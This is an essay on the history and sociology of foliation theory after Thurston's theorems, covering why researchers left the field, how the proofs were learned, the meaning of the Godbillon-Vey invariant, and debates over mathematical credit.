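In 1972 so many people wanted to attend a week on foliations in the Swiss village of Plans-sur-Bex that the organisers nearly had to turn some away, and the classroom ran short of chairs. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos write that the field "stagnated" after Thurston's results, and that the foliation group at Orsay eventually disappeared. Laudenbach was in a position to know, because he helped run a seminar at Orsay in the late 1970s. But he and Papadopoulos then quote Thurston's paragraph about the evacuation of the field, and they may have relied on it.

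Two accounts from 2012, the year Thurston died, tell much the same story. MacTutor's *Thurston AMS*, an obituary from the American Mathematical Society, says he had settled so much of the subject that it "seemed to be finished". Scientific American's *The Mathematical Legacy of William Thurston (1946-2012)* describes mathematicians advising their students to avoid a field in which one man seemed to be proving everything. These accounts add little evidence because they are probably retellings of Thurston's essay, which had been in print for eighteen years and whose various editions have more than 900 citations by Hanna and Larvor's count.

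Neither Thurston nor Laudenbach and Papadopoulos give yearly figures for papers, theses or students. The case for a decline is therefore based on people's memories, which don't show how steep it was.

Other mathematicians remember continuing to work on foliations. Vlad Sergiescu, one of those whose recollections Laudenbach and Papadopoulos collected, joined a seminar in Lille in 1976. Gilbert Hector ran it, and the participants included Gérard Duminy, Étienne Ghys and Aziz El Kacimi-Alaoui. They worked on what the Godbillon–Vey number measures, a question Dennis Sullivan had raised in a course at Orsay in 1973. Thurston had shown that the number can take any real value, but not what a foliation with a non-zero value must look like. The Lille group studied resilient leaves, which spiral back onto themselves, and Duminy proved that a foliation without any has Godbillon–Vey number zero. His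 proof split the invariant into two factors, one of which behaves like a measure. This let people use methods from ergodic theory, the statistical study of dynamical systems. So while others were leaving the field, a new group was forming around a question that Thurston's theorem had made more pressing.

Some graduate students also kept working on foliations. At Strasbourg, Reeb and Godbillon supervised theses on foliations with extra geometric structure in the directions across the leaves. Edmond Fedida defended his in 1973, Bobo Seke in 1977 and Slaheddine Chihi in 1979. In Japan, Takashi Tsuboi wrote a master's thesis on foliations in 1978. He later extended the Godbillon–Vey invariant to less smooth foliations, which led him to characterise cobordism in terms of the invariant. This result is close to the question Lawson had left open in 1974, whether two foliations with the same Godbillon–Vey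 number must be cobordant.

Tsuboi's thesis also suggests that gaps in proofs can go unrepaired when few people work in a field. In 1978 Carlos Palmeira published a theorem that the space of leaves determines a foliation of a simply connected space by planes. His proof assumed that any infinite braid in the plane extends to a continuous deformation of the whole plane. Tsuboi had counterexamples to this claim, so he left the three-dimensional case out of his own, weaker theorem. *Problem List on Foliations and Diffeomorphism Groups* (Eynard-Bontemps, Meigniez and colleagues, 2025) records that he was still asking for a replacement argument at a conference in 2024. Busy fields have unrepaired gaps too, so a single case is limited evidence, though 46 years is a long time for a gap to remain.

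Published lists of open problems give a rough idea of how active the subject was. In *Problem Set*, Hurder (2006) names two collections of foliation problems from 1976, one from a meeting at Stanford and one from Rio de Janeiro. He then names lists from Rio in 1992 and Santiago de Compostela in 1994, and he compiled his own at a conference in Łódź in 2005. The sixteen-year gap between 1976 and 1992 fits Thurston's account quite well but does not prove it, because specialists can meet without publishing a list, as they did in Warsaw in 2000. People could also still fill two collections with open problems in 1976, the year Thurston's codimension-one theorem appeared.

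### What was left to do

Thurston had said at the time that the subject was not finished. According to Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, the introduction to the 1976 paper that supposedly finished it calls for further work, especially with the more geometric methods of his predecessors. He added that "the theory of analytic foliations still has many unanswered questions."

Thurston's theorem settles when a foliation exists but gives little information about how its leaves behave. One open area concerns minimal sets. A minimal set is a closed collection of leaves, each of which comes arbitrarily close to every point of the collection. In codimension one it can be a single compact leaf, the whole manifold, or a set whose cross-section is a Cantor set, like the one left by repeatedly deleting the middle third of every interval. Hurder listed several "venerable" problems about this last type for smooth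 enough foliations, including whether such sets always have volume zero and whether the rest of the manifold always falls into finitely many pieces. John Cantwell and Lawrence Conlon had answered yes when a finite set of rules generates the pattern, but in 2005 the general problems were still open. These problems support Thurston's claim that interesting questions remained, but they are also some evidence against his guess that the remaining questions were approachable.

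The theory of taut foliations offers the clearest case of questions that people could approach. A codimension-one foliation of a 3-manifold is taut if every leaf meets some closed loop that always crosses the leaves. Reeb's foliation of the 3-sphere is not taut, because a path that crosses into one of its solid tori has to stay there and cannot close up. By Novikov's theorem, no foliation of the 3-sphere is taut. Every closed 3-manifold has a foliation, but not all have a taut one, and knowing that a manifold does reveals a good deal about it.

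Thurston himself found one reason for this in 1976. The plane field of a foliation assigns a whole number $e(S)$, its Euler class evaluated on $S$, to each closed oriented surface $S$ in the manifold. If two surfaces, suitably oriented, together bound a region, they get the same number. Suppose the foliation is taut and $S$ has no loop that shrinks to a point in the manifold but not on $S$. Roussarie and Thurston showed that one can then push $S$ until it is either a leaf or tangent to the leaves only at finitely many saddle points. In the second case the leaves cut $S$ in curves, and by the Poincaré–Hopf theorem there are exactly $|\chi(S)|$ saddles. At each saddle the chosen direction across the surface either agrees with the direction across the leaves or opposes it. Up to sign, $e(S)$ is the number of saddles of the first sort minus the number of the second, so $|e(S)|\le|\chi(S)|$. For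 a compact leaf $L$ the planes are the tangent planes of $L$ itself, which gives $|e(L)|=|\chi(L)|$. If $S$ and $L$ together bound a region, then

$$|\chi(L)|=|e(L)|=|e(S)|\le|\chi(S)|.$$

If we ignore spheres, a compact leaf of a taut foliation is therefore as simple as any surface that could replace it. Topologists often want to know the simplest surface of a given kind, such as one spanning a knot, and a taut foliation helps them recognise it.

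Thurston left three conjectures on this subject, and they took 44 years to settle, although students had heard that the subject was finished. David Gabai, who had been his student, proved two of them in 1983. He also showed, as the Université Lyon 1 states his theorem, that every closed irreducible 3-manifold with non-zero second real cohomology has a taut foliation. Roughly, these are the manifolds in which every sphere bounds a ball and some surface fails to separate the manifold. The last conjecture, a converse to the inequality above, predicts that a class is the Euler class of some taut foliation if it satisfies the inequality for all surfaces, with equality for at least one, and meets a simple parity condition. In *The fully marked surface theorem*, Gabai and Mehdi Yazdi (2020) supplied the missing step in a disproof that Yazdi had begun, and gave infinitely many manifolds where the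 conjecture fails. Yazdi now asks whether it becomes true on a suitable finite covering of the manifold.

Later work also made progress on existence, the part of the subject Thurston had solved. Thurston's 1976 construction produces foliations with many compact leaves. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos report that Gaël Meigniez has returned to Thurston's ideas and found a way to avoid compact leaves in higher dimensions. He showed that every closed connected manifold of dimension at least four with Euler characteristic zero has a smooth codimension-one foliation in which every leaf is dense. So Novikov's theorem has no counterpart above dimension three.

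Meigniez went further in a talk at the Friday Fish seminar in November 2025. He presented the elements of a proof that, on a closed manifold of dimension four or more, the space of smooth foliations by surfaces has the same weak homotopy type as the space of all 2-plane fields (abstract in Friday Fish, *A full h-principle for foliations by surfaces of higher codimensions*, 2025). Roughly, this extends Thurston's 1974 result from single plane fields to whole families of them. If one can deform the plane field of one foliation into that of another, one can also do it passing only through foliations.

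The 2024 conference at CIRM, a research centre near Marseille, produced problems in eight areas, including analytic foliations. Eynard-Bontemps and colleagues single out the Haefliger–Thurston conjecture and the L-space conjecture. The first concerns the auxiliary classifying space from Thurston's work in codimension $q$. Haefliger and Thurston could shrink spheres of dimension up to $q+1$ in this space, and the conjecture is that this is possible up to dimension $2q$. The L-space conjecture is that a closed 3-manifold with the same rational homology as the sphere has a taut foliation exactly when an invariant called Heegaard Floer homology is larger than the minimum possible, and exactly when its fundamental group has an ordering that left multiplication preserves. Topologists could not have stated the L-space conjecture in 1976, because Heegaard Floer homology was invented much later.

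Later work supports Thurston's claim that the field was not exhausted, but this is clear only in hindsight. Taut foliations became important because of Gabai's later work, which a student choosing a thesis topic in 1975 could not have foreseen. To such a student, the famous problems seemed to have been solved, and Thurston, who worked faster than anyone else, was still working on those that remained.

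### Invariant theory after Hilbert

Invariant theory was already a standard example of a subject that one person was supposed to have killed. It studies expressions in a polynomial's coefficients that stay the same under a change of variables. For $ax^2+bxy+cy^2$, a substitution of determinant 1 generally changes $a$, $b$ and $c$ but not $b^2-4ac$. Nineteenth-century specialists spent decades computing finite lists of invariants from which one could build all the others. In 1890 David Hilbert proved that such a list always exists, but his proof did not produce the list. Within a few decades hardly anyone worked on the subject.

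The resemblance to foliations is fairly close. In both cases, specialists had built up examples by hand before someone settled the general existence question with a method that gave little idea of what the objects look like. He then moved on to other work.

Charles Fisher studied the decline of invariant theory as a sociologist of knowledge in *The death of a mathematical theory* (1966), and followed the careers of its specialists in *The Last Invariant Theorists* (1967). He did not think the content of the mathematics alone could explain the decline. He argued that groups of mathematicians disagree about whether a theory is unimportant, too hard or too computational, and that in effect the argument ends only when one of the groups disappears. Scientists tend to think that good work attracts attention on its merits, and they notice the importance of training successors only when a speciality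 is rising, falling or under attack. Fisher also had a counterexample to the idea that a decisive theorem must end a subject. Kurt Gödel showed that Hilbert's main goal in logic, a proof that mathematics is consistent and complete, was impossible, but Hilbert and others kept working on logic because there were many other questions to try.

One reviewer of *The death of a mathematical theory* objected that Fisher had not properly understood the symbolic method, which the specialists used for their calculations, and that this method would have died anyway because its uses were too limited. The objection is reasonable, and a similar one applies to foliations. If Lawson was right, the older ways of foliating particular manifolds were already in decline before Thurston's theorem appeared.

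Walter Whiteley, who worked in invariant theory as a student, described its decline in *The Evolution of Mathematical Theories* (Whiteley 1999), making clear that some of what he reported was hearsay. By his account, the leading people left, and two of them, Emmy Noether and Bartel van der Waerden, deliberately kept the subject out of the algebra textbook that trained the next generation. Whiteley himself left because he realised that almost nobody was interested in what he might write. Twenty years later he published another part of his thesis because people in computational algebraic geometry now wanted the results. Parshall (1990), in *The One-Hundredth Anniversary of the Death of Invariant Theory?*, had already questioned whether the subject had died.

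If Fisher is right about successors, foliation theory should have survived wherever somebody senior kept taking students, regardless of what Thurston had proved. France roughly fits this pattern. Hector had a seminar in Lille, and Reeb and Godbillon had doctoral students in Strasbourg, while the group at Orsay disappeared.

### How much of it was Thurston's doing

They mostly took up Thurston's next subject. In the autumn of 1976 Valentin Poénaru brought Thurston's notes on surfaces to a gathering at the nearby research institute IHÉS, and he, Laudenbach and Albert Fathi spent that academic year working through them in a seminar at Orsay. When Thurston came back to Plans-sur-Bex in 1978, they wanted his help with a step about surfaces. Norbert A'Campo, who had found foliations of 5-manifolds, agreed to give a graduate course on hyperbolic geometry, which he first had to learn. Laudenbach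 and Papadopoulos list three theses on surfaces and three on 3-manifolds at Orsay and Paris 7 in the 1980s.

Gilbert Levitt recalls being advised to change topics as a student. In about 1975 or 1976, David Epstein was still giving a graduate course on foliations at Orsay, much of it on Thurston's theorem in higher codimension. Levitt began a doctorate there the following year. His supervisor, Harold Rosenberg, set him to study Thurston's own thesis on foliations of 3-manifolds, and Levitt's first paper was more or less a write-up of it. Rosenberg then advised him to turn to foliations of surfaces, which have singular points and which Thurston was using in his new theory. This took Levitt out of one part of foliation theory and into a neighbouring topic where interesting things were happening, but he does not recall anyone telling him that the field was finished.

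At Orsay, then, the attraction of the new work explains the departures at least as well as discouragement with the old. Thurston was the cause either way, but if people left to join him in his next subject, rather than because he had solved everything in foliations, they gained a new subject in place of the old one. Most of them seem to have been pleased with the change. Attraction cannot explain everything, since Thurston remembered the warnings as coming before he left the field himself. If he had the order right, some people were already staying away while he was still proving theorems about foliations.

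Fashion must have played a part as well. Sergiescu remembers great excitement around 1970, when Bott's theorem, Haefliger's classifying space and the Godbillon–Vey number had all just appeared. Interest would probably have fallen from that peak whoever solved the main problems. In the same essay, Thurston noted that mathematicians follow fads because most of them "don't like to be lonely", and find it hard to stay excited about a subject without colleagues who feel the same. A few departures can therefore lead to more, since each one makes the subject a little lonelier for those who remain, as Whiteley found in invariant theory.

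Thurston's work in contact geometry suggests that a decisive theorem from him was not enough to empty a field. A contact structure on a 3-manifold is a plane field that is as far as possible from being integrable, such as the one given by $\omega=dz-x\,dy$. In 1971 Robert Lutz and Jean Martinet proved that every closed orientable 3-manifold has one. In 1975 Thurston and H. E. Winkelnkemper published a new proof that takes up less than a page. Contact geometry did not stagnate, and Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, who make the same contrast with foliations, call it still extremely active in France. The comparison is imperfect because Thurston was simplifying a known result and the existence problem in higher dimensions remained open, so he had not taken the main problem away from other researchers.

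The evidence best supports a narrow version of the claim that Thurston caused people to leave. He found the conditions under which foliations exist, so people who had come for that problem had little reason to stay. His speed probably also put some students off the remaining problems, although the evidence is mostly his own memory of what people told him. He did not empty the whole field. Work continued in Lille, Strasbourg and Japan, and his own student had transformed part of the subject by 1983. Nobody knows how many people would have stayed if Thurston had proved the same theorems and then not started something more exciting.

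## Why published proofs were hard to learn

Thurston thought his own papers had helped to drive people out of foliations. He had written them in a "conventional, formidable mathematician's style", and many students and mathematicians were discouraged by how hard it was to learn the proofs of the key theorems. But most mathematicians publish in that style, and most fields survive it. If Thurston was right, something about foliations must have made the style more harmful there.

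### From a mental model to a printed page

Thurston estimated that a mathematician can often explain the proof of a significant new theorem to a colleague in the same subfield within minutes, and to a roomful of specialists in an hour. The published version is 15 or 20 pages long, and the same specialists need a few hours or days to read it. These are rough figures from his own experience.

The author starts with a mental model, which may consist largely of pictures, motions and comparisons. Thurston's example was the derivative, which one can think of as the slope of a tangent line, a speed, the best straight-line approximation, or what the graph looks like under an ever stronger microscope. Most of these differences disappear in a formal definition, so a reader who has only the definition cannot tell which picture the author was using. Drawings help less than one might expect, because people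 are much better at taking in pictures than at drawing the ones in their heads.

In conversation the author can gesture and sketch, and the listener can interrupt when he is lost. In a recollection published by Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, Dennis Sullivan describes asking Thurston what a horocycle was. Thurston told him to stay where he was, walked off into a meadow, and announced that Sullivan was on the circumference of a circle with Thurston at its centre. He walked much farther and shouted the same thing, then farther still, until nobody could hear him. A horocycle is the curve that these circles approach as the centre moves to infinity. In ordinary plane geometry this is a straight line, but in the hyperbolic plane it is a new kind of curve.

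A talk loses some of this, because speakers are more formal and tend to stick to a prepared outline, and audiences rarely ask the questions most of them have. In a paper, the author translates the ideas into symbols and logic, and the reader has to translate them back.

How much work it takes to read a published proof depends on what the reader already knows. Thurston compared a paper to the 16-page manual for a new toaster, which people who understand toasters don't need to read. A specialist recognises several paragraphs of formulas as the usual way of expressing a familiar idea and skips ahead, while an outsider has to work through every line and may still miss the idea.

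Sullivan also recalls a seminar in Colorado in 1980 or 1981 at which Dan Rudolph spent an hour on a new proof of a theorem in ergodic theory. The original proof had needed a short course. Thurston, who had arrived late, said at the end that one should just imagine an infinite string of beads on a wire, with finitely many missing, and slide them all to the left. Sullivan writes that this was another proof, "up to some standard bookkeeping". Thurston's description was enough for someone who could supply the bookkeeping, but anyone else would have been better off with Rudolph's hour-long explanation.

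Which parts of a proof are hard also depends on the reader's field. At a 1980 workshop on his 3-manifold theorem, Thurston found that he could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to understand them. For other parts, it was the analysts who needed only two minutes. A speaker who knows the audience can adjust the explanation, but a printed paper gives everyone the same text.

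### What readers of the foliation papers had to know

Thurston called foliation theory a "young, opportunistic subfield" whose researchers did not share a standard background. He drew on any mathematics he had learned. His papers gave his conclusions and top-level reasoning but explained little of the background, and he did not think they could have explained much more.

The construction in Thurston's four-page 1972 note on the Godbillon–Vey number depends on polygons in the hyperbolic plane, but none of the six works the note cites mentions hyperbolic geometry in its title. The titles concern the new invariant, Haefliger's theory, Mather's work on the classifying space, vector fields on the circle, and some examples of foliations that Thurston and Harold Rosenberg had not yet published. Norbert A'Campo, a specialist in foliations, recalls that he first saw hyperbolic geometry at work when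 Thurston explained this result in 1972.

Even expert readers had to fill in details themselves. Milnor answered the preprint with a five-page letter, longer than the printed note. On the first page he checked that the invariant still makes sense on a space with pieces missing, as long as the foliation is simple enough near the gaps. He then applied this to two copies of a polygon glued together. Francis Sergeraert remembers somebody at Orsay trying to find a mistake in the result.

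The 1976 paper on codimension one required different background, because its last step uses Herman's theorem about diffeomorphisms of the circle. Albert Fathi, who began graduate studies at Orsay in 1971, recalls that Herman's work on tori used hard analysis, including methods developed to study the long-term stability of planetary orbits. A topologist could cite the theorem without following its proof, but would then be taking on trust the step on which the whole construction depends.

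Thurston also never published his thesis or delivered the manuscript of the lectures he gave at a 1976 summer school in Varenna, Italy. For the 1974 International Congress of Mathematicians, he summarised his major results in three pages. There he defined a foliation as "a manifold made out of a striped fabric", with infinitely thin stripes and no space between them. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos think this conveys the meaning better than any formal definition, and they may be right. Thurston was evidently willing to put his pictures into print, but readers also needed to know how to get from the picture to the proof, and three pages left no room to explain that.

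### What wobbles, and around what

Thurston's example of an unhelpful remark was that the Godbillon–Vey invariant measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation. He admitted that the remark had remained mysterious to most of the mathematicians who read it. The invariant is the integral of $\eta\wedge d\eta$, where $\eta$ records how the gap between neighbouring leaves changes along a leaf. Drawing $\eta$ as an arrow makes the wobble easier to see.

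At each point of a leaf, we can draw an arrow within the leaf that points the way the gap to the next leaf narrows fastest. Its length $k$ is the relative rate of narrowing. The gap between parallel planes is constant, so there is no arrow. If the leaves are the pages of a book fanned out around its spine, the gap is proportional to the distance $r$ from the spine, so the arrow points towards the spine and has length $1/r$.

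A path that crosses the leaves at right angles has to bend towards the arrow, because the leaves converge in that direction and each one is tilted slightly relative to the last. The path's curvature is $k$. In the book, the path is a circle round the spine. The arrow points at the spine all the way round, so the pages always tilt about the same axis. There is no wobble, so the integrand is zero.

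In other foliations, the arrow turns around the path as the walker crosses from leaf to leaf. The leaves' direction of tilt changes gradually, like that of a coin settling on a table as its lowest point moves around the rim. Because the walker is also moving forward, the tip of the arrow traces something like a helix. *Godbillon-Vey Invariants of Non-Lorentzian Spacetimes and Aristotelian Hydrodynamics* (2023) compares this motion to the wobble of a spinning body whose axis of symmetry is tilted away from its angular momentum.

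To measure the turning, one has to allow for the way the leaves stretch and shear from one to the next. At each point, take the line in the leaf at right angles to the arrow. Along this line the gap is momentarily constant. Carry the line to the next leaf along the perpendicular paths, and compare it with the constant-gap line that the next leaf already has there. Let $\rho$ be the rate at which the two directions separate, per unit of distance walked. Then, up to sign,

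$$GV=\int_M k^2\rho\,dV .$$

The factor $k$ is squared because $\eta\wedge d\eta$ contains $\eta$ twice. *A metric formula for the Godbillon-Vay invariant for foliations* (Reinhart and Wood, 1973) expresses the integrand in standard geometric quantities. In its notation, $\rho=\tau-h(B,N)$, where $N$ is the direction of the arrow and $B$ is the direction of the constant-gap line. The torsion $\tau$ is the rate at which the path twists out of the plane in which it bends, and $h(B,N)$ corrects for the curving of the leaves.

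This explains why Reeb's foliation has Godbillon–Vey number zero. Each of its solid tori unrolls into a cylinder. By symmetry, each perpendicular path and its arrow lie in a plane through the axis. The constant-gap lines are circles around the axis, and the paths carry each circle to another such circle. The arrows never turn, however long they are, so $\rho=0$.

In Roussarie's example the constant-gap lines do turn. We measure lengths so that the directions $A$, $E$ and $F$ are perpendicular and have length one. The leaves contain $A$ and $E$, and the walker crosses them along $F$. The gap changes by a factor of $e$ for each unit of distance along $A$ and does not change along $E$, so $k=1$ and the constant-gap lines run along $E$. On the unit tangent vectors of a hyperbolic surface, these lines follow horocycles. Because $[F,E]=-2A$, a line carried along $F$ separates from the next leaf's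 own constant-gap line at a rate of 2. The integrand therefore has size $1^2\cdot 2=2$, which agrees with the earlier value of $-2$ times the volume.

Reinhart and Wood needed four pages to make two words precise, and their paper appeared only a year after Thurston's note, so people who knew enough differential geometry could decode the remark. Physicists have since used the invariant as well. *Godbillon-Vey Helicity and Magnetic Helicity in Magnetohydrodynamics* (Webb, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) computes it for magnetic fields used as models in solar physics.

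But we can know what wobbles at each point without knowing how the leaves behave over long distances. Hurder and Langevin (2018), in *Dynamics and the Godbillon–Vey class of C1 foliations*, still describe the relation between the invariant and the geometry and dynamics of a foliation as an open problem. A clearer paper in 1972 would not have removed all of the mystery, because some of it was in the mathematics itself.

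### How people learned the proofs

People often learned Thurston's theorems from someone other than Thurston. Valentin Poénaru recalls that several mathematicians tried to explain the codimension-one theorem to him and his colleagues at Orsay, but always got bogged down before reaching the main point. He found Robert Edwards's later lectures on it illuminating, and compares them to a play, with suspense and a *coup de théâtre*. The proof suits this treatment because nothing in the construction prepares an audience for Herman's theorem at the end.

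The theorem on higher codimension was similarly hard to learn. Levitt remembers that much of Epstein's graduate course at Orsay was devoted to trying to understand the proof, although Thurston had lectured on it there three or four years earlier. Students elsewhere who had only the paper must have found it even harder.

Fathi attended the 1976 summer school in Varenna, where Thurston was one of the three lecturers. Fathi best remembers what he calls an "Aha!" moment, when another lecturer, André Haefliger, privately explained how Thurston used a geometric argument to extend Herman's result from tori to all closed manifolds. Herman's analysis could not be adapted to the general case.

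These memories are about forty years old and come from contributors to a tribute, nearly all of whom had successful careers in or near the subject. People who gave up on the proofs and left mathematics had no reason to contribute, so the recollections probably understate how hard the proofs were to learn.

Some people, however, mastered the proofs quickly. The Bourbaki seminar in Paris invites mathematicians to report on important recent work, usually by others. In the academic year 1976–77, within about a year of Thurston's paper on codimension one, Robert Roussarie reported on it in 17 pages. The next year Sergeraert reported on the work of Mather and Thurston that connects foliations with groups of diffeomorphisms. Takashi Tsuboi later circulated a pamphlet that explains the central map of that theory in pictures.

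Easier proofs, such as those of Schweitzer and Larcanché and of Meigniez, came later. *Foliation surgeries and the concordance groups of foliated spheres* (2025) adapts one of Thurston's constructions to spheres of dimension $2q+1$, producing a family of explicit Haefliger structures of codimension $q$ whose Godbillon–Vey numbers take every real value.

Other proofs in the field besides Thurston's needed this kind of work. Duminy never published the papers containing his theorem on resilient leaves and the Godbillon–Vey number, and Cantwell and Conlon wrote an account of his results. Hurder and Langevin later proved the theorem directly, using standard methods from dynamical systems instead of the subtle structure theory Duminy relied on. Their proof shows how a non-zero Godbillon–Vey number produces a resilient leaf, which Duminy's did not.

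Mathematicians did absorb the foliation proofs, but slowly and in small numbers. By the late 1970s several people could explain them without Thurston, and others have since adapted them and used the ideas on new problems. The slowness and the small numbers probably reinforced each other, since hard proofs discouraged newcomers, and fewer newcomers meant fewer people who might find an easier proof.

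### The case for written proofs

Jaffe and Quinn replied to Thurston's essay in *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"*, agreeing that conventional papers are a poor way to introduce a subject. But they thought Thurston was describing the level of understanding that a teacher might want to give students, which is enough to appreciate a result but usually not to apply or extend it. For that, people need papers, which they called "the whetstones which give the final edge to mastery". Papers also supply techniques for other problems and help readers who are far from the main research centres or who come to a subject a generation later. They suggested that Thurston, a mathematician of extraordinary power, could learn what he needed informally but should not assume that others could do the same.

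Jaffe and Quinn also disagreed with Thurston about what makes a result reliable. Thurston had written that in his experience documents supported the knowledge of a community but "were not really primary", and he cited the experts' early confidence in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Jaffe and Quinn replied that the same experts had said only the details could settle the matter, and that in December 1993 the details were still inconclusive. The gap in the proof supports their point. They were less fair in presenting Thurston as favouring less emphasis on rigour, since he had said explicitly that he did not want to weaken the standard of proof.

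The history of foliations supports Thurston's view of how people enter a subject. His main theorems were in print, with proofs, but readers at Orsay still needed Epstein's course and Edwards's lectures. Thurston's own later lectures were not always enough either. Michel Boileau heard him speak in 1984 on a geometrization theorem for orbifolds, which are spaces like manifolds but with certain singular points. Boileau understood the ideas only thirteen years later, when he and two colleagues began to write out a complete proof. His experience is very close to what Jaffe and Quinn meant by a whetstone.

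Jaffe and Quinn are also right about readers who come later. Thurston observed that a group can keep its ways of thinking alive in conversation for years, even when its papers leave them out. Newcomers take the written version more literally, and the formalism gradually displaces the ideas. When most of the group leaves, there are fewer people to ask and the papers matter more. Meigniez and others could return to Thurston's proofs decades later because he had published them. When work was unpublished, someone else had to write it up first, as Cantwell and Conlon did for Duminy and Levitt did for much of Thurston's thesis. Later readers needed a written proof that also explained the background, but in the 1970s Thurston had neither the time nor, by his account, the space to write one.

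Difficulty alone cannot explain why people left, though. Poénaru and Fathi both got the explanations they needed, then turned to Thurston's theory of surfaces. His notes outlined it with definitions, pictures and statements of results. Fathi and Laudenbach worked on the details almost every day and took a couple of years to produce a usable manuscript. The new subject was probably no easier to learn than foliations, but most of its proofs were still unwritten.

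## Credit and motive: what was left for others to do

The other cause Thurston gave for the departures was that he had already proved and published the theorems about foliations that many people had hoped to prove. His theory of surfaces had left plenty of proofs unwritten, which gave others the opportunity to write them. When he started out, Thurston assumed that mathematicians wanted answers, in the form of powerful theorems they could apply to further questions, and he supplied them. He later concluded that people want to understand things for themselves even more than they want answers, and that "in our credit-driven system, they also want and need theorem-credits", meaning recognition for being the first to prove a result.

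### Goals and the team

Thurston thought that the emphasis on theorem-credits slows mathematics down. In his account, when a group of mathematicians develops a shared set of ideas, somebody will almost inevitably prove certain theorems along the way. The group can sometimes guess what the theorems will be, but it is much harder to guess who will prove them. A few "point people" have better chances, but whoever succeeds relies on what they learned from the others.

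Thurston compared this to soccer. A game may have only one or two goals, but nobody thinks the other players wasted their efforts, because people judge the team as a team. A mathematical team also has to absorb a theorem and use it after someone proves it, which is why he thought that theorems are wasted if nobody else learns them.

The comparison with soccer leaves out how mathematicians earn a living. A soccer club pays its defenders whether or not they score, but universities mostly hire and promote mathematicians for their own results. Thurston wrote about this "fiercely competitive system" of grades, letters of recommendation, hiring decisions and prizes. He had become a professor young, and by his own account he later felt no strong need to compete for more credits. A graduate student in foliations who had not yet proved anything still needed credit to build a career.

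Credit also affects what people go on to do. Thurston had often seen a mathematician from the middle of the pack prove an important theorem and then become much more productive. He thought this happened partly because the person gained confidence and partly because colleagues took them more seriously and shared more ideas with them. The theorem also usually came from a new way of thinking, which would work on other problems. If he was right, someone who proves most of the main theorems in a field probably keeps some colleagues from becoming as productive as they could have been.

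### Dead areas

A year before Thurston's essay, Jaffe and Quinn had described a similar problem with incomplete proofs. Suppose a famous mathematician X announces a theorem but only outlines the proof. Completing it may take somebody else years, but mathematicians traditionally don't give credit twice for the same result, so that person is only "filling in the details of a theorem by X". If X had called the statement a conjecture, the same work would earn far more credit, as verifying a conjecture of X. People therefore avoid the topic, and it becomes what Jaffe and Quinn call a "dead area". The gaps often remain until someone working on a separate topic, where nobody else has claimed the credit, happens to develop the techniques that fill them.

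Jaffe had experienced something like this while trying to prove that phase transitions, abrupt changes like freezing, occur in relativistic quantum field theory. In 1973 two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced that they had proved it. Two years later no proof had appeared, so Jaffe and his colleagues James Glimm and Thomas Spencer resumed their work and eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement a couple of years after that.

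Thurston gave complete proofs of his main foliation theorems, so nobody had to finish them. As in Jaffe and Quinn's examples, the credit was gone before others could earn it. But the remedy Jaffe and Quinn proposed would not have helped foliations. They wanted to give people a reason to complete an outline by reserving a major share of the credit for whoever supplies the rigorous proof, and in foliations that person was Thurston. In their reply to his essay, they agreed that the stress on theorem-credits hides the work of the team, but they applied this mainly to speculative mathematicians, saying that these mathematicians should share credit with those who prove their claims.

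Whether a proof is complete and whether a community has absorbed it are separate matters, and all four combinations occur:

| | Absorbed | Not absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete** | Arnold's and Moser's proofs about disturbed orbits | Thurston's codimension-one theorem in the first years after 1976 |
| **Incomplete** | Hodge's theory of harmonic forms | Dobrushin and Minlos's 1973 announcement |

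In 1954, Andrei Kolmogorov announced that many regular motions, of the kind found in idealised planetary systems, survive a small disturbance. Most people thought his outline was not enough to reconstruct a proof from. Vladimir Arnold later gave a complete proof for the analytic case, and Jürgen Moser gave one for the smooth case in 1962. Jaffe and Quinn tell this as a cautionary tale, but Arnold and Moser did receive credit, since the subject is now called KAM theory after all three men. Others also absorbed their methods, including Herman, who used methods of this kind in the work on tori that Thurston needed for his foliations.

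W. V. D. Hodge found that one can study the shape of a manifold through special differential forms called harmonic forms. Michael Atiyah writes in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, a collection of replies to Jaffe and Quinn, that Hodge's proof was essentially faulty because he didn't know enough analysis. Better analysts supplied correct proofs. They evidently thought the job worth doing even though Hodge kept most of the credit.

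Other contributors to the collection also doubted that credit matters as much as Jaffe and Quinn believed. The physicist Daniel Friedan thought that rigorous work already earns substantial credit if it is especially difficult, contains original ideas, or shows that the original claim was wrong. Routine proofs perhaps earn little, but he wasn't sure they deserved more. Morris Hirsch objected to one of Jaffe and Quinn's main historical examples, Henri Poincaré's 1895 paper *Analysis Situs*, which founded algebraic topology. They blamed Poincaré's loose arguments for the fifteen or twenty years that passed before the subject really developed. Hirsch replied that Poincaré had proved quite a lot by the standards of his time, and that the rest of mathematics was not yet ready to use it. The historian Jeremy Gray added that perhaps ten people could follow Poincaré at his most inspired, and they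 were all busy with their own work.

These replies show that the rule against giving credit twice has exceptions, even when the first proof was complete. A new proof of a known theorem can earn credit for its ideas, as later proofs of Thurston's theorems did. But a student can hardly plan a thesis around finding a better proof than Thurston's.

### A model of the choice

A simple model can make the choice facing such a student explicit. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let the value of entering a field be

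$$V = pC + U - L,$$

where $p$ is the chance of being the first to prove a worthwhile theorem, $C$ is the credit for doing so, $U$ is the value of understanding the subject, and $L$ is the cost of learning it. The student enters if $V$ is greater than the value of the best alternative, which we set at 2. Let $C=10$, $U=4$ and $L=5$.

If everyone works at a steady rate and finds the proof at a random time, each person's chance of being first is proportional to their speed. Suppose the student's rivals are together as fast as the student. Then the student's chance of being first is $p=1/(1+1)=0.5$. If a competitor eight times as fast as the student joins, $p$ falls to $1/(1+1+8)=0.1$.

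| | $pC$ | $U$ | $L$ | $V$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, before the competitor arrives | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | enters |
| Student, after | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | goes elsewhere |
| Student, after, if the proofs are easier to learn | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | enters |
| Specialist who already knows the field, after | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | stays |

Only $p$ changes between the first two rows, so the student stays away because the expected credit has fallen. Once that credit is nearly gone, the decision depends on $U-L$. A student who valued understanding at more than 6 would still enter.

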